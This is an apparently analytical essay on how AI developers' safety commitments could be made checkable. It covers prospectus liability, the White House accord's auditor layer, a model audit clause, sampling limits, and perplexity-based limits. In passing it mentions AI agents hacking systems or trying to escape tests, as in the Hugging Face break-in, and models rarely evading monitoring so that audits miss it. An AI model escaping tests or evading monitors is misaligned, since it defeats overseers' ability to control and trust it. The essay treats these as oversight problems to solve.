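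The European code limits vagueness better, because a signatory's framework has to define levels of risk and explain which ones the company would accept. A regulator can then object that a framework is inadequate even if the company followed every word. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required reasonable safeguards and outside audits regardless of what a company had promised. OpenAI now supports some fixed duties too. It lobbied against SB 53 the year before, but in August it asked California to require monitoring and stronger security while models are still in development, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. Darren Kimura of the company AI Squared, a critic quoted in the article, warned that such rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

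### Can Anthropic's shareholders hold it to its word?

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it became liable for what it told investors in its prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration document, which includes the prospectus. They do not have to prove that the company knew the statement was wrong, as they would in an ordinary fraud case.

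How much this helps depends on how Anthropic worded its safety statements. The examples below are illustrations and not quotations from the prospectus.

| Type of statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "We are committed to developing AI safely" | Puffery |
| "We assessed every model we released under our safety policy" | Grounds for a claim if false |
| "We intend to delay a model if its risks are too high" | Grounds for a claim only if the company did not intend this at the time |
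| "We may change our safety policies" | Protects the company, unless it had already decided on a change and hid it |

The last type is probably the most important. If a prospectus accurately explains that Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, investors have little ground for complaint when it does. But a warning can also mislead. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a claim proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent, which had left its warnings about security risks unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic could face a similar claim if it described a failure of its safeguards as only a possibility when one had already happened.

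Federal law usually protects companies' forecasts and statements of plans if they come with adequate warnings, but that statutory protection does not cover an initial public offering. A safety plan in Anthropic's prospectus therefore has slightly less protection than the same plan in a later annual report, though courts may still consider any warnings that accompany it.

Investors must also have lost money. Suppose a company sells shares at $100, and they fall to $70 when investors learn that the company never ran the tests it described. A buyer could claim up to $30 a share, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. If the shares stayed above $100, the buyer would have no damages under section 11, however dangerous the untested model was. Breaking a safety promise might even raise the share price, if it let the company release a profitable model sooner.

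Statements outside the prospectus come under the general securities-fraud rules, which require proof that the company knew it was misleading investors or was reckless about it. These rules cover Amodei's announcement of a 14-day wait, which he made in his essay after the offering. If Anthropic never intended to observe the wait, investors who lost money because of the deception might have a case, but they probably would not if Anthropic meant to observe it and later changed its mind.

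The offering also makes it easier for shareholders to sue to enforce Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares, which in a company of Anthropic's size would cost billions of dollars. Once the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, an amount a foundation or a few wealthy critics could afford.

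Shareholders would still find it hard to win. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Directors' duty to balance interests also doesn't require them to keep any particular promise. Shareholders would have a better chance against directors who never considered safety than against directors who carefully discussed a safety promise before dropping it.

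## What would make an AI commitment checkable?

A shareholder or an attorney general who takes a broken promise to court has to prove the breach to a judge who was not there. Contract theorists therefore distinguish two kinds of fact. A fact is observable if the parties to an agreement can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider with the power to enforce the agreement. (This is narrower than verification in arms control, which includes evidence that only the parties ever see.)

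Suppose a developer promises a government testing team "adequate access" to a new model, then gives it three days on an interface that drops one request in five. Both sides know the access was poor, but if the testers call it inadequate and the developer calls it adequate, a judge might have no basis for choosing between them. If the developer had promised 14 days and 10,000 answered requests a day, the judge could tell from the server logs whether it had kept its promise.

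Oliver Hart, who signed the November statement against Anthropic, won his Nobel prize largely for studying contracts with gaps. Parties leave gaps because they cannot foresee every case, or because they know no court could establish the facts. In Hart's theory, whoever controls the relevant asset decides what the contract leaves open. An AI developer controls the model, the logs and the staff who ran the tests, so a gap in its commitment usually benefits the developer.

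Most outsiders can't observe the developer's conduct. They can check a commitment only if it produces evidence that leaves the company and its wording lets them tell from that evidence whether the company kept it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 White House pledges but not this accord.

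The text is at least easy to find. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, noted, Trump published it the same day. This was an improvement on August, when, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, the government withheld a different set of rules for AI developers. The accord is two pages long, and one page is signatures. It asks each company for four layers of "controls and audits":

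1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
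4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above.

The internal team resembles what other industries call internal audit. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes such a team as reporting directly to the board and independent of senior management. The accord provides for reports to the board but does not require the team to be independent of the managers whose controls it checks.

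Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning, and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no penalty, creates no regulatory requirement and gives nobody a right to complain. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they were committed to the steps regardless.

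A developer that broke the accord might still suffer for it. The administration had shown in its dispute with Anthropic what it could do to a developer that displeased it. But it could also overlook a breach by a company it favoured, or punish a company it disliked that had kept the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force responsible for AI adopted its charter in October. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the talks with Anthropic.

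The September text had no dates. The task force and the companies agreed on some dates on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them in a table. The last column in the version here is an assessment of what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Commitment | Would an outsider know? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company says so |
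| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Only if the company says so, and missing the date may not be a breach |

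Only the roadmap commitment includes a duty to tell anyone. There is no deadline for finishing an audit or for having the safeguards themselves fully in place.

The December statement also changed some of the accord's wording. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes it as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". In September the auditor's job was to assess the company's controls, not to monitor its models. The statement also replaced "unintended ways" with "unexpected ways". Since the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer might well expect an agent to try to escape a test without intending it to. These changes may just be a press officer's paraphrases, but both texts are public and nobody has said which prevails.

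Press reports altered the terms again. The White House had said the companies "will aim" for their board committees to meet by the end of January, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, wrote that the committees "must meet" by then. Faisal also pointed out that nobody had defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover.

### What the auditor layer leaves open

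The third layer of the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), requires a company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". "Independent" presumably rules out a subsidiary, but a company could still satisfy the text in some undemanding ways.

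| Question | What the accord provides | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Nothing | Pick a firm that already sells it other services |
| Who pays? | Nothing, though "hire" in December implies the company | Renew the contract each year if it likes the results |
| What can the auditor see? | Nothing | Supply documents that it has selected |
| What standard applies? | "As intended" | Use its own unpublished design for each control |
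| Who sees the findings? | The board committee | Tell nobody else |
| What follows a failure? | The committee ensures that the company fixes it | Set no deadline and keep using the model |

The standard is the most serious gap, because the company decides what it intends. OpenAI's after-the-fact reviews of how its staff used coding models would have passed an audit against that standard in February if the company intended nothing more, no matter how little harm the reviews prevented.

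### A model clause

A version of the auditor layer that outsiders could check might read as follows.

1. A body that the company does not control will choose the auditor from firms that earned less than 5% of their income from the company in the past three years. The appointment lasts four years. The company cannot end it early, and the body cannot renew it.
2. The company will pay a fixed fee to that body, which will pay the auditor regardless of the findings.
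3. The audit covers every model that the company trains with more than 10²⁶ operations, including models that only its staff use. The auditor chooses which logs, test results and employees to examine, and the company provides them within ten working days.
4. The auditor judges conduct against the company's published description of its controls, in the version in force on the day. It also gives an opinion on whether each control could prevent the harm it addresses.
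5. For each control, the auditor reports "worked", "failed" or "could not determine". The board committee and a named government office receive the full report on the same day. The company publishes the verdicts and a summary within 30 days. It may remove details that would help an attacker, and the auditor states whether the removals mislead.
6. If a control fails, the company has 30 days to repair it. After that, it stops using the affected models, internally and externally, until the auditor confirms the repair.
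7. The company or the government office may take a disputed verdict to three arbitrators, who decide within 21 days and publish the result.

The terms on selection and payment exist because an auditor who depends on a client has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for four more years. If a critical report makes losing the client 30 percentage points more likely, the auditor's expected loss from reporting a problem is $2.4 million. If hiding the problem carries a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million in other business, the expected loss from hiding it is only $1 million. When the developer can neither end nor renew the appointment, the auditor no longer risks the $2.4 million by reporting the problem.

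There is good evidence from pollution auditing that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they check don't choose or pay them and someone rechecks their work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone would recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one mattered.

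The drawback is that few organisations know how to audit a frontier developer, and the 5% limit could exclude a small specialist group with one large client. Somebody also has to run the appointing body. Faisal reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but the forum is an industry group and could not credibly choose its own members' auditors. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* draws on the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions to argue that an oversight body needs funding that the company cannot take back when it dislikes a decision.

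Letting the auditor choose any evidence creates a security risk, because a thief could bribe or hack each additional person with access to logs and unreleased models. It also takes up engineers' time. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from California's SB 53 and will become outdated as developers learn to train strong models with less computing power.

Judging a company by the published text in force on the day stops it from relying afterwards on its own account of what it had intended. Tech Policy Press similarly asks for standards "beyond the company's power to change out of day-to-day convenience". However, the company may publish a less ambitious description, so the clause also requires an assessment of whether each control could work. That assessment is a matter of opinion, and two competent auditors could disagree.

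Publication exposes the company to rivals and lawyers, and may lead its staff to write less down. But without it, the public would learn nothing from the audit. An auditor who never got the logs for a control should also have to report "could not determine", because readers may assume the control worked if the report leaves it out.

The duty to stop using a model is the most expensive term. A minor fault in a logging tool could take a model that earns $10 million a day out of use for a month, losing $300 million, and an auditor may hesitate to write "failed" for that reason. A real agreement would therefore need at least two grades of failure. An arbitration clause would let someone outside the company press a complaint, as the Bangladesh Accord let unions do, but a court would enforce an award only if the clause were part of a signed contract. Even if the agreement were only a voluntary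 pledge, anyone could see whether the verdicts appeared on time.

### What can an audit establish?

Audits are best at establishing whether something happened. In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised such a review of the policy's main procedural commitments about once a year. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's files could probably have found out in a day whether the Safety Advisory Group received a report on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy before the launch, but could not have settled what "in conjunction with" meant in OpenAI's framework, because that is a question of interpretation.

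A compliance review also differs from an evaluation, in which outsiders test the model itself. Whether a developer followed its procedures does not establish whether its model is dangerous. The accord lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator" but gives both the same task of checking controls.

How much an auditor can conclude depends on access. Suppose a developer promises to monitor every internal session with a new model, and an auditor picks 60 sessions at random. If 5% of sessions went unmonitored, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.5% went unmonitored, the chance drops to 26%, and the auditor would need nearly 600 sessions to get back to 95%. If the developer picks the sessions, finding no problem means very little at any sample size. The rarest failures may also be the worst, since a model that evades monitoring might do so only a few times.

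In 2026, researchers proposed grading frontier AI audits by assurance level, so that readers know what they can and cannot conclude from each one. They also want audits to cover the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. A narrower audit would have missed much of what went wrong before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff saw warning signs and let the test continue.

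Payment is only one source of conflicts of interest. Evaluators often want early access to models for their own research, and a company can stop inviting those who embarrass it. Some used to work for a developer or hope to later. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight. The same question applies to any arrangement where the developer decides who gets access and can later withdraw it.

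Confidentiality limits what an audit can show the public, even when the auditor is good. The auditor may see how a company protects its model weights but can't describe it, so readers get a verdict without the evidence and have to trust the auditor instead of the company. This is still an improvement if the auditor has less to gain from a favourable answer and can lose its licence or be sued for a careless one. AI auditors have no established licensing system. The six signatories of the accord gave themselves four weeks to hire from a field that is still small, which makes them more likely to hire people they already know.

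### Can a supplier check on its customer?

OpenAI defended its contract with the Pentagon by saying that running its own safeguards in the cloud would let it independently verify that the department did not cross OpenAI's red lines. OpenAI could observe some of the department's conduct this way, because it would see the requests and answers and could use classifiers (programs that sort requests automatically) to flag suspicious requests.

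But whether a use is allowed depends largely on facts that aren't in the request. An analyst could upload a table of phone locations and ask which devices spend the night at the same address. Neither the table nor the question would show whether the phones belong to Americans, how the department got the data, or what it will do with the answer. So the software might not distinguish a banned surveillance project from an authorised search for a foreign spy.

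The volume of requests makes this harder. Suppose the department sends a million requests a day and 100 of them break the terms. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would produce 10,089 flags a day, only 90 of them correct. OpenAI's staff with security clearances would have to examine about 10,000 harmless requests a day to find those 90 violations, and would still miss ten. They could reduce the workload by making the classifier less sensitive, but then they would miss more.

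OpenAI also has a commercial reason not to find violations, and its staff could not publish classified evidence if they found any. The arrangement may therefore help OpenAI keep its promise while giving the public almost no way to check whether it has. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* proposes a neutral auditor acceptable to both the company and the government, and a right for the company to know why the government considers its use lawful. An auditor with clearances could examine the source of the data as well as the request. The Pentagon would have to agree, which seems unlikely given how it responded to Anthropic's milder demands.

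### A panel of experts

Even a perfect auditor needs to know what a commitment's terms mean. Parties who expect to argue over a term can name someone to decide it, or replace it with a number. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's own board would decide when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Large sums depended on the board's decision because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

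According to press reports in late 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can apply this test, but it measures commercial success as much as intelligence, so a highly intelligent system that OpenAI gave away would fail it.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so neither company could decide alone. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But in the announcement the companies did not name the experts or say who would choose them, what definition of AGI they would use, or whether they would publish their reasons. The private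 contract may fill these gaps, which are much the same as those in the accord's auditor layer.

The panel has since lost much of its importance. Under revised terms that the companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments are capped and run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so a declaration would no longer end them. The companies seem to have found a date and a cap easier to accept than a definition of intelligence. The public terms don't make clear whether the panel still has anything to decide, and it does not appear to have ruled on anything.

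### A numerical limit

In a post on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them calling this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Outsiders would find that commitment very hard to check, since no one has defined what would count as surrendering control.

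Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had already argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. If it gave one fragment a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the losses are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, here 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments.

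The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on internal code that OpenAI kept out of training, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. The typical probability a model gave to the correct fragment therefore rose from 37% to 47%. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

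A commitment based on perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, would be easier to check than one based on a word like "superintelligence", because developers already measure loss and the result is a single number. It would also improve on a limit on computing power, because a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model without using more of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays this argument from a member of the evaluation group METR, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure. Mowshowitz considered it a good candidate for one measure among several.

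Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why the two companies' figures are not comparable. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and the average loss also depends on how a company divides text into fragments. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the file into 100 fragments and the other into 120, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.75. Only the second company would have crossed a limit of 0.76.

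Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve the fragment problem. Solving the other problem would require a shared test text that none of the companies had trained on. A third party would have to keep the text secret and run the test on each company's unreleased models, so a numerical limit would still need something like an auditor. OpenAI's essays do not mention outside checks, but Kaplan suggested evaluators embedded in the companies.

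Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results. By his figures, GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss would have treated them the same. If developers could not improve pretraining further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path".

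Both companies have interests here. A measure that OpenAI has tracked since at least 2019 suits OpenAI, and a developer that expects to gain from reinforcement learning might not want attention to move there. But Kaplan's point about GPT-4o and o1 does not depend on his motives, and it seems decisive against using loss as the only limit. Loss would work better as a trigger. Once a model passed an agreed figure on pretraining loss or on a shared test of the finished model, a panel would have to meet and assess what the model could do. The figure would prevent arguments about when to start, and the panel could consider abilities that the figure missed. The parties would still need a way to revise the figure, such as a consultative commission.

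### The case for leaving terms open

A precise commitment can be worse than a vague one, because nobody can write good terms for a technology they don't yet understand. Contract theorists take this problem as seriously as the problem of proof. If developers had agreed on a limit in 2023, they might well have chosen pretraining loss, and a year later that limit would not have caught o1. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge stopped being informative within a few years. Outdated precise terms can also do harm, because a company will spend money meeting them and can point to them when critics ask for something better.

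Precise commitments also distort effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when only some parts of a job are measurable, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the others, so it can be better to reward none of the parts. A developer that promises 14 days of outside testing can keep that promise while choosing slow testers and ignoring what they find. If it promises "adequate" testing instead, it has to think about what would be adequate, and a cautious company unsure how much is enough may do more than 14 days' worth.

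People who deal with each other repeatedly can often enforce commitments without a judge. If a testing team sees that a developer is being evasive, it can warn colleagues, refuse to endorse the model or stop helping. The team only has to be able to observe the conduct. An engineer may tell the testers far more over the phone than a lawyer would allow in a formal report. Detailed contractual duties can destroy that candour, and much of what matters in safety work, such as reporting a worrying result early, is impossible to specify in advance.

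Vague terms also make an agreement easier to sign. Musk signed the same accord as OpenAI's president while he was still fighting OpenAI in court, and Amodei signed alongside a government that his company was suing. The six companies probably would not all accept the model clause above. A loose agreement that all six sign may do more good than a strict one that only two sign, particularly if legislators later build on it.

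These arguments are strongest when the other party can see what the developer does and can respond. The public usually can do neither, so an open term leaves it relying on the developer's judgement. The arguments also concern the substance of a commitment, such as which tests to run and for how long, which does change with each generation of models. There is much less change in the need to settle who decides, by what date, on what evidence, and who hears the answer. A developer could promise to test each model "adequately", let an auditor it did not choose decide what that means, and publish the auditor's decision before release. "Adequately" would still be vague, but anyone could check whether the decision had been published and what it was.
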